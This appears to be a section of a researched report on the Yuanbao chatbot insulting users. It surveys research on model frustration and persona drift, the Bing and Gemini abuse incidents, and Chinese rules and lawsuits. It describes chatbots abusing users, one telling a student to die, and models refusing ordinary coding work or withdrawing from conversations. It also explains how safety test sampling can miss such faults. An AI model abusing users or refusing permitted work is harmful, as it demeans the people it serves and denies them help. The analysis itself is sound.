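A few replies in these experiments came closer to irritation with the user. Gemini 2.5 Flash said it would no longer respond to messages such as "Wrong", and Grok 4.1 told a user to "drop the pretense". Shah found that when the rejections included insults such as "Are you stupid?", Gemma's frustration levelled off earlier and at a lower level, but more of it took the form of blaming the user. In one reply, Gemma wrote "your continued negative input creates a conflict", which is much more formal than Yuanbao's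 swearing.

*How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to Yuanbao's situation. It tested eight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3 Max, in English and Chinese, and some of the tasks involved code. Over five turns, the scripted user went from a neutral request to sustained personal abuse. On the fifth turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused outright to continue in 24 of 48 conversations, Qwen in 13 and DeepSeek in 10. Four of the eight models never refused outright, and none did in the first three turns. The overall rates were similar in the two languages.

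Such a refusal is at most a polite version of "get lost". One of Gemini's was "Understood. I will leave the conversation here." Guey and colleagues did not score whether replies insulted the user, so their figures can't show how often that happened. In a smaller comparison where the user was frustrated but not abusive, only 1 of 64 final replies was an outright refusal. That comparison is more relevant to Jianghan, who denied provoking Yuanbao, and it suggests that ordinary impatience rarely makes a model withdraw, let alone swear.

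### Do long conversations change answers or character?

Separately, long conversations can make answers worse. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete tasks into pieces that a simulated user revealed one at a time. In one maths problem, the user first asked how long it would be before Jay was ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentioned that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and that some of them melt.

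Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, average performance was 39% lower when instructions were spread over several messages than when the model received everything in one. DeepSeek's R1, which Yuanbao offered, fell from 99.4 to 70.9 out of 100 on coding tasks. The models' best results dropped by 16%, but the gap between their good and bad runs more than doubled. They often guessed at missing details and then built on their wrong answers. The effect appeared even in conversations of two turns. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to misunderstandings between the user and the model rather than a lack of ability.

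None of this measures tone, and a model can be rude or polite whether or not its code works. Worse answers could still lead to hostility indirectly, because users reject them more often, and rejections set off Gemma's frustrated responses. If Yuanbao's fixes kept failing, Jianghan would have had to keep asking.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looks more directly at character. The researchers recorded the internal numbers of three open models as they behaved normally and as they played up to 275 roles, such as a ghost or a consultant. They subtracted the average for the roles from the average for normal behaviour to get the "assistant axis", the same kind of subtraction that produces a persona vector. A low reading on the axis means the model has moved away from its usual persona. In a related analysis of traits, "calm" lay near the assistant's end and "bitter" near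 the other.

Lu and colleagues then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The readings fell when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature, but fell only slightly in coding and writing conversations. Requests to edit or refine something were among the messages that kept a model in its usual persona. Each reading depended much more on the latest message than on the previous reading.

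These results count against persona drift as an explanation for Yuanbao's insults, since Jianghan wanted help with code and the February user wanted changes to a picture. But Lu and colleagues did not design their coding conversations to test constant rejection. In Dhoot and Shah's rejection tests, Gemma 3's readings moved much further from its baseline in a neutral coding conversation than Gemma 4's did.

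*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found more drift in real coding work. The researchers gave 23 models the history of a 1,242-turn session with a coding agent, cut off at various points, followed by an unrelated question. Seventeen models sounded noticeably less like a standard assistant than they did after meaningless text of the same length. Typically, a model named Python as its favourite programming language instead of saying that it had no preferences. The drift often appeared early rather than growing with the conversation, and the models used to judge it disagreed about its size. The study did not measure hostility.

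Lu and colleagues also found a way to limit drift, which they call activation capping. While the model writes, software checks its reading on the axis and applies a simple rule:

new reading = the larger of the old reading and a set minimum

If the minimum is 4, the software raises a reading of 1 by 3 and leaves a reading of 6 unchanged. In tests with prompts designed to make models take on a harmful persona, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without making the models less capable. Nobody appears to have tested whether capping reduces rudeness after repeated requests for revisions.

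### Bing in 2023 and Gemini in 2024

In February 2023 Microsoft opened its Bing search engine's chatbot to early testers, and some soon posted hostile replies they had received from it. One had asked when a new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022 and, as the user kept correcting it, wrote that the user had "not been a good user". In a two-hour conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, it told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

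Microsoft wrote on 15 February that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or lead it to reply in a tone Microsoft hadn't intended. It said long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. Two days later, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 a day. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the context. Microsoft began relaxing the limits within days.

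A cap is a sensible quick remedy if the context is the problem, because a new session removes both the rejections and the hostile replies. But it doesn't show that length alone was the cause. Roose had asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", the kind of question that produced drift in Lu and colleagues' experiments. The *Avatar* argument is probably the best public precedent for Yuanbao because the user kept telling the chatbot that it was wrong, although that user was disputing a fact and not asking for changes.

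Gemini, by contrast, abused a user who had not been rejecting its answers. In November 2024 it told a graduate student in Michigan that he was "a burden on society" and asked him to die. He had been using it for homework about older adults, and over about 20 prompts the conversation had covered subjects such as elder abuse. The public transcript shows ordinary answers until the abusive message, which came in reply to a true-or-false question. Google said the message was nonsensical and broke its policies, and that it had taken steps to prevent similar ones.

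A chatbot can therefore abuse a user without a build-up of complaints. The length of the conversation may have played a part, but there is no sign that the tone changed gradually. Google's explanation was about as informative as Tencent's.

### How well does this explain Yuanbao?

The wording of the January insults is the strongest evidence for this explanation, because complaints about a requirement and wasted time would suit a conversation full of revisions. The explanation could also account for the second insult, if the first was still in the context. When the calmer Gemma had to finish badly frustrated replies, it kept the same tone 38% of the time, whereas only 0.3% of its replies in the ordinary tests were highly frustrated. These figures come from different set-ups, and continuing a frustrated reply is easier than starting a new one. But if an insult had a similar effect on Yuanbao's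 model, a second one within two hours would not be very surprising.

However, the number of turns in January is unknown. Jianghan could have made dozens of requests in two hours, or made three and spent the rest of the time testing the code. It is also unclear whether the requests were rejections. "Make the stickers bigger" asks for a change but doesn't imply that the model's last answer was wrong. In Soligo and colleagues' tests, messages such as "Continue" caused no build-up of frustration, while "That's wrong" caused a lot. Ordinary change requests fall somewhere in between, and Shah lists small edits among the things still to test.

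The February user gave only about five instructions, but they were closer to rejections because he was responding to results he disliked. Gemma 3 showed high frustration within five turns, while models from other developers mostly stayed calm for eight. Microsoft's original five-turn cap might not have prevented the insult. The obscenity in the greeting picture doesn't obviously show impatience with the work.

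Revision is one of the most common uses of a chatbot. Suppose 100,000 people a day asked Yuanbao for five or more changes. If one in 1,000 of those conversations ended in abuse, there would be 100 cases a day, and many more people would probably have complained. Repeated requests therefore can't be enough by themselves to make a model hostile. At most, they made an insult more likely in a model that already had some weakness, perhaps from its post-training or its hidden instructions.

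Tencent could check this by running Soligo and colleagues' two main controls on Jianghan's conversation. The first would replace each complaint with "Continue", and the second would keep the complaints but hide Yuanbao's earlier replies. If the insults disappeared in the first test, the complaints were part of the cause. If they disappeared only in the second, something in Yuanbao's own replies had triggered them.

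## Which Chinese rules cover a chatbot that insults its user?

When Jianghan posted the insults on 2 January 2026, China's main regulation for chatbots forbade harm to people's mental health and reputation, which might cover some abusive replies, but it did not mention insults. Six days before the post, the internet regulator had published a draft that banned insults by humanlike chatbots. The final version took effect only in July, and it probably excludes help with code.

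### The rules in force in January

The main regulation is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other government bodies. Since August 2023 it has applied to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, so it covered Yuanbao.

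Article 4 bans several kinds of content by name, such as pornography and harmful false information, but not insults. A separate clause forbids harming other people's physical or mental health, or infringing their rights to reputation, honour, privacy and the use of their likeness. "Other people" presumably includes Yuanbao's users. But one or two rude replies would annoy most people without harming their mental health, and an insult normally damages someone's reputation only if others see it.

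Article 14 requires a company that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities. Tencent therefore had to do this in January only if the insults were illegal content. Article 9 gives chatbot companies the same responsibilities as producers of online content, and China's 2020 rules for those producers list content that insults others as illegal. On that reading, Tencent should have told the regulator about Jianghan's case. But the 2020 rules mainly concern material that people publish, so a private reply is a borderline case. In its reported statements, Tencent doesn't mention telling the regulator.

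The 2023 measures also require companies to give users an easy way to complain and to publish deadlines for responding. Users can also complain directly to the authorities. Inspectors can make a company explain its training data, the rules its data labellers follow and how its algorithms work, so they could demand much of what Tencent has not published about Yuanbao. The penalties are mild unless another law sets heavier ones. Regulators can warn the company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem, and they can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious.

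### Can a chatbot pass the safety tests and still insult someone?

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which sets more detailed requirements, took effect on 1 November 2025, two months before the insults. It is a recommended standard, as the "T" in its number, GB/T 45654, indicates, but companies have good reason to meet it because it supports the official filing process for chatbots that can influence public opinion.

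The standard lists 31 risks in training data and generated content. Seven concern other people's rights, but none is specifically about insults. The closest are harm to mental health, damage to reputation and a catch-all for "other legitimate rights". A tester could count "get lost" under the catch-all or decide that it was merely rude.

| What testers check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
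| Replies to test questions, judged by people | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the listed risks |
| Replies to test questions, judged by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
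| Training data, judged by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |

A chatbot can pass these tests and still insult someone. The company draws the 1,000 questions at random from a bank of at least 2,000, which must include at least 20 on each of the seven rights risks. If a bank of 2,000 had only that minimum, 140 questions would concern people's rights, and about 70 of them would appear in the sample. A model could give unacceptable replies to all 70 and still score about 93% if its other replies were acceptable. Only about 10 of the 1,000 questions would concern harm to physical or mental health.

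The 90% mark is less alarming than it sounds, because the test questions target the listed risks, which ordinary requests rarely involve. But the procedure samples individual questions rather than two-hour coding sessions, and a sample of 1,000 replies would almost certainly miss a very rare fault.

The standard's requirements for word filters wouldn't help much with insults either. A company needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords, but the list only has to cover the 17 risks concerning banned political and social content and discrimination, so a company could leave out "SB" and still comply.

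Refusals are closer to what happened to Jianghan. The standard requires a model to answer every question that isn't obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to obtain illegal or unhealthy content. A chatbot that tells a user to fix the code themselves, even politely, fails this requirement. The test for wrongful refusals is unlikely to detect such a failure, though, because its required topics include Chinese history, customs, gender and health, but not programming.

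The limits on training data also allow many hostile comments from programmers. A company must reject a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". Rahman and colleagues labelled 0.76% of GitHub conversations as toxic, so GitHub would be well below the limit even if all of those conversations counted as illegal or unhealthy.

The standard from the Standardization Administration of China requires providers to monitor their services regularly after release and promptly correct safety problems, for instance by targeted further training. Tencent's promise of "optimizations" therefore roughly matched what the standard already required. Providers must also give users summary information about the models their services use, but they don't have to identify the model behind each reply.

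### The rules on humanlike AI

The CAC published its draft measures on humanlike AI services on 27 December 2025 and accepted comments until 25 January. In January Li linked the draft to Yuanbao, pointing out that it would require companies to prevent their models from generating insults. The draft had no legal force, so Tencent could not have broken it.

The draft covered products that imitate human personality, thinking and communication and interact emotionally with people. Yuanbao's chatty tone might have been enough to meet that definition. In a commentary for the law firm Han Kun, 贾 and 龙 (2025) were unsure whether the draft covered purely informational conversations.

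*Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the CAC and four other departments released the final measures on 10 April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July. City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026) includes the two provisions most relevant to Yuanbao.

Article 8 bans content that insults or defames others. It also bans "verbal violence" and similar content that harms the user's dignity and mental health. This second ban fits the January replies much better than anything in the 2023 measures, because it explicitly protects the user and applies even if nobody else sees the insult. It is somewhat unclear whether the ban covers an insult that harms the user's dignity but not their mental health.

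Article 2 limits the measures to services that provide sustained emotional interaction, such as care, companionship and support. It excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research where they don't involve such interaction.

The ban on verbal violence would probably not apply if the same conversation took place today. Jianghan asked Yuanbao to repair a double-click feature, which is a job for a work assistant. The conversation may have been sustained, since the two insults came within two hours, but debugging isn't emotional interaction in the sense of care or companionship. The insults don't change that, because the definition depends on the service a company offers rather than the tone of one faulty reply.

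The ban could also protect users who ask for code if the regulator looked at Yuanbao as a whole. Some people use the same general chatbot to get code and to talk about personal matters such as a divorce, and Tencent has encouraged a more personal relationship by making Yuanbao more humanlike. Those personal conversations might bring the entire service within Article 2.

段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, treat "sustained" as the key word. They say the measures mainly target long-term emotional companionship and don't cover a single exchange with a customer service bot. They advise companies to start from what a product does, but a product like Yuanbao handles both single exchanges and long-term companionship. 董 and 汪 (2026), in a law journal article on the measures, argue that the definitions still need work and propose a general definition with a list of examples.

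If the measures did apply, Yuanbao's size alone would require Tencent to carry out a safety assessment and submit it to the provincial regulator, as services with one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must. Regulators could also summon the company's legal representative after a safety incident. For violations that no other law punishes, a company that refuses to correct the problem, or whose case is serious, must stop the service and may be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000). The maximum doubles if the violation harms someone's life or health. These fines are trivial for Tencent, so an order to suspend Yuanbao would be the more serious threat. The draft had no fines of its own.

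### Could the user sue Tencent?

Chinese civil law protects a person's reputation and dignity. The Shanghai judge Wu Yihui, in 第一财经's *00后朋友圈骂前老板“老登”被起诉* (2026), describes reputation as society's overall assessment of someone's character, standing, credit and ability. To decide whether someone has infringed it, a court considers whether the reputation suffered, whether a wrongful act by the defendant caused the harm, and whether the defendant was at fault.

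In Wu's case, a former employee called an ex-boss a "forty-year-old geezer" on WeChat and accused him of misconduct. Only former colleagues could see the post, but the court thought it could still damage his standing among them. The case ended in mediation and an apology. In a debt dispute reported by 郭 (2026) in the Yangtse Evening Post, a court in Anhui went further and ordered a man to apologise and pay 3,000 yuan in costs because he had sworn at his creditor where their acquaintances could read it.

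A reputation claim would probably fail for lack of damage. Only Jianghan saw Yuanbao's insults until he or she posted them, and people who read the post had more reason to think badly of Tencent than of an anonymous user.

Laws against public abuse have the same problem. China's revised law on minor public order offences, which took effect the day before Jianghan's post, lets police fine or detain people who insult others "publicly". In July 2026 the government published a draft law against online abuse. The draft defines such abuse as "concentrated or sustained" attacks on someone's rights, according to 钛媒体, so two rude replies from a chatbot would hardly count.

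Dignity is a more promising basis for a claim. Besides named rights such as reputation, the Civil Code protects personal interests arising from human dignity, and an insult can violate these even if no one else sees it. But compensation for emotional distress requires serious distress, which would be hard to show here. A court could order an apology, but Tencent had already apologized.

China's consumer protection law also forbids businesses from insulting their customers. Jianghan would have to show that a person who uses a chatbot for code is a consumer, which is doubtful if the code was for work. Tencent could argue that a faulty output isn't an insult by the company.

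A December 2025 ruling would partly support that reply. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a claim by a man named Liang after a chatbot he used invented a university campus. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the chatbot kept insisting that the campus existed, then promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong and suggested that he sue. Liang sued for nearly 10,000 yuan. The court held that an AI system has no legal standing to make promises and that the developer had not authorised it to make any on the company's behalf.

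The court also classed the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so Liang had to prove that the developer was at fault. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) reports that he failed because the developer had warned users that answers could be wrong, completed the required filings and used several layers of safeguards. Liang had also suffered no actual harm.

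Tencent could offer a similar defence, and passing the national standard would help it. But the Hangzhou court said companies have stricter duties to review their models' output for toxic, harmful or illegal content than for inaccurate content. An insult is closer to toxic content than to a factual mistake, so Jianghan would have a somewhat better case on fault than Liang did. Jianghan would still have to prove harm, and most evidence of fault would be on Tencent's servers.

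Later guidance is broadly similar. In March 2026 the president of the Supreme People's Court told the national legislature that courts had allowed a "margin for error" in innovation (Dang, 2026, *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care*). In September the court issued 24 provisions on AI disputes, which *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* (Zhao) describes as guidance on existing law. Under the provisions, liability normally depends on fault, and judges should consider how well the company could foresee and control the risk and what it did to prevent harm. The man who received the February insult might have a stronger argument than Jianghan, because Tencent knew by then that Yuanbao could abuse users.

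Under the same guidance, a company may be liable if it doesn't act promptly after receiving proper notice that its service is generating content that infringes someone's personality rights. This rule works best when the harm continues, as with a cloned voice. The Beijing Internet Court has ruled that an AI-generated voice infringed a voice actor's rights, and National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* (2025) reports that the top court endorsed the decision as an example for other judges. The rule is less useful against a private insult because the harm is mostly done by the time the user can complain.

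No Chinese court appears to have ruled on a chatbot that insulted its own user.

### Did a regulator or court act against Yuanbao?

There is no public sign that a regulator punished Tencent for the insults or that either user sued. DoNews's list of Yuanbao stories includes no penalty, official summons or lawsuit over the insults. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because Chinese regulators can question a company without announcing it, and a small settlement could easily stay private.

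By July 2026, the CAC had taken action against more than 14,000 products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content in the first stage of its campaign against the misuse of AI, according to a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. The newsletter's summary of the campaign doesn't mention Yuanbao, whose two known insults, each followed by an apology, would have been minor by comparison.

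### How do incident monitors class the harm?

The labels that incident monitors give a case have no legal effect. The AI Incident Database lists this case as incident 1382, *Tencent's WeChat-Integrated Yuanbao Chatbot Reportedly Insulted User During Coding Debug Request*, and labels it "Exposure to toxic content", within the broader category of discrimination and toxicity. The entry also lists AI as the main cause and classifies the harm as unintentional and occurring after the system's release. These labels come from a risk classification developed at MIT, and the entry marks them "Machine-Classified".

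The labels are reasonable, but the entry wrongly lists RedNote among the AI systems involved. RedNote was only where Jianghan posted the screenshots. The AI Incident Database also seems to have no separate entry for the February picture.

The OECD's monitor lists psychological harm to consumers in the January case, and both psychological harm and harm to "human or fundamental rights" in the February case. The accompanying text states that the February insult violated the user's "personality rights", though no court had ruled that it did. The monitor marks its summaries and reasoning as AI-generated but not its harm labels, so it is unclear whether a person chose them. The OECD also warns readers not to report anything in the monitor as its official view.

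The added rights label doesn't show that the February insult was legally more serious. The AI-generated reasoning for the February case refers to dignity, reputation and the man's likeness, while the January reasoning refers only to offensive language. But an insult to Jianghan's intelligence raises the question of dignity just as much as an obscenity about someone's mother.
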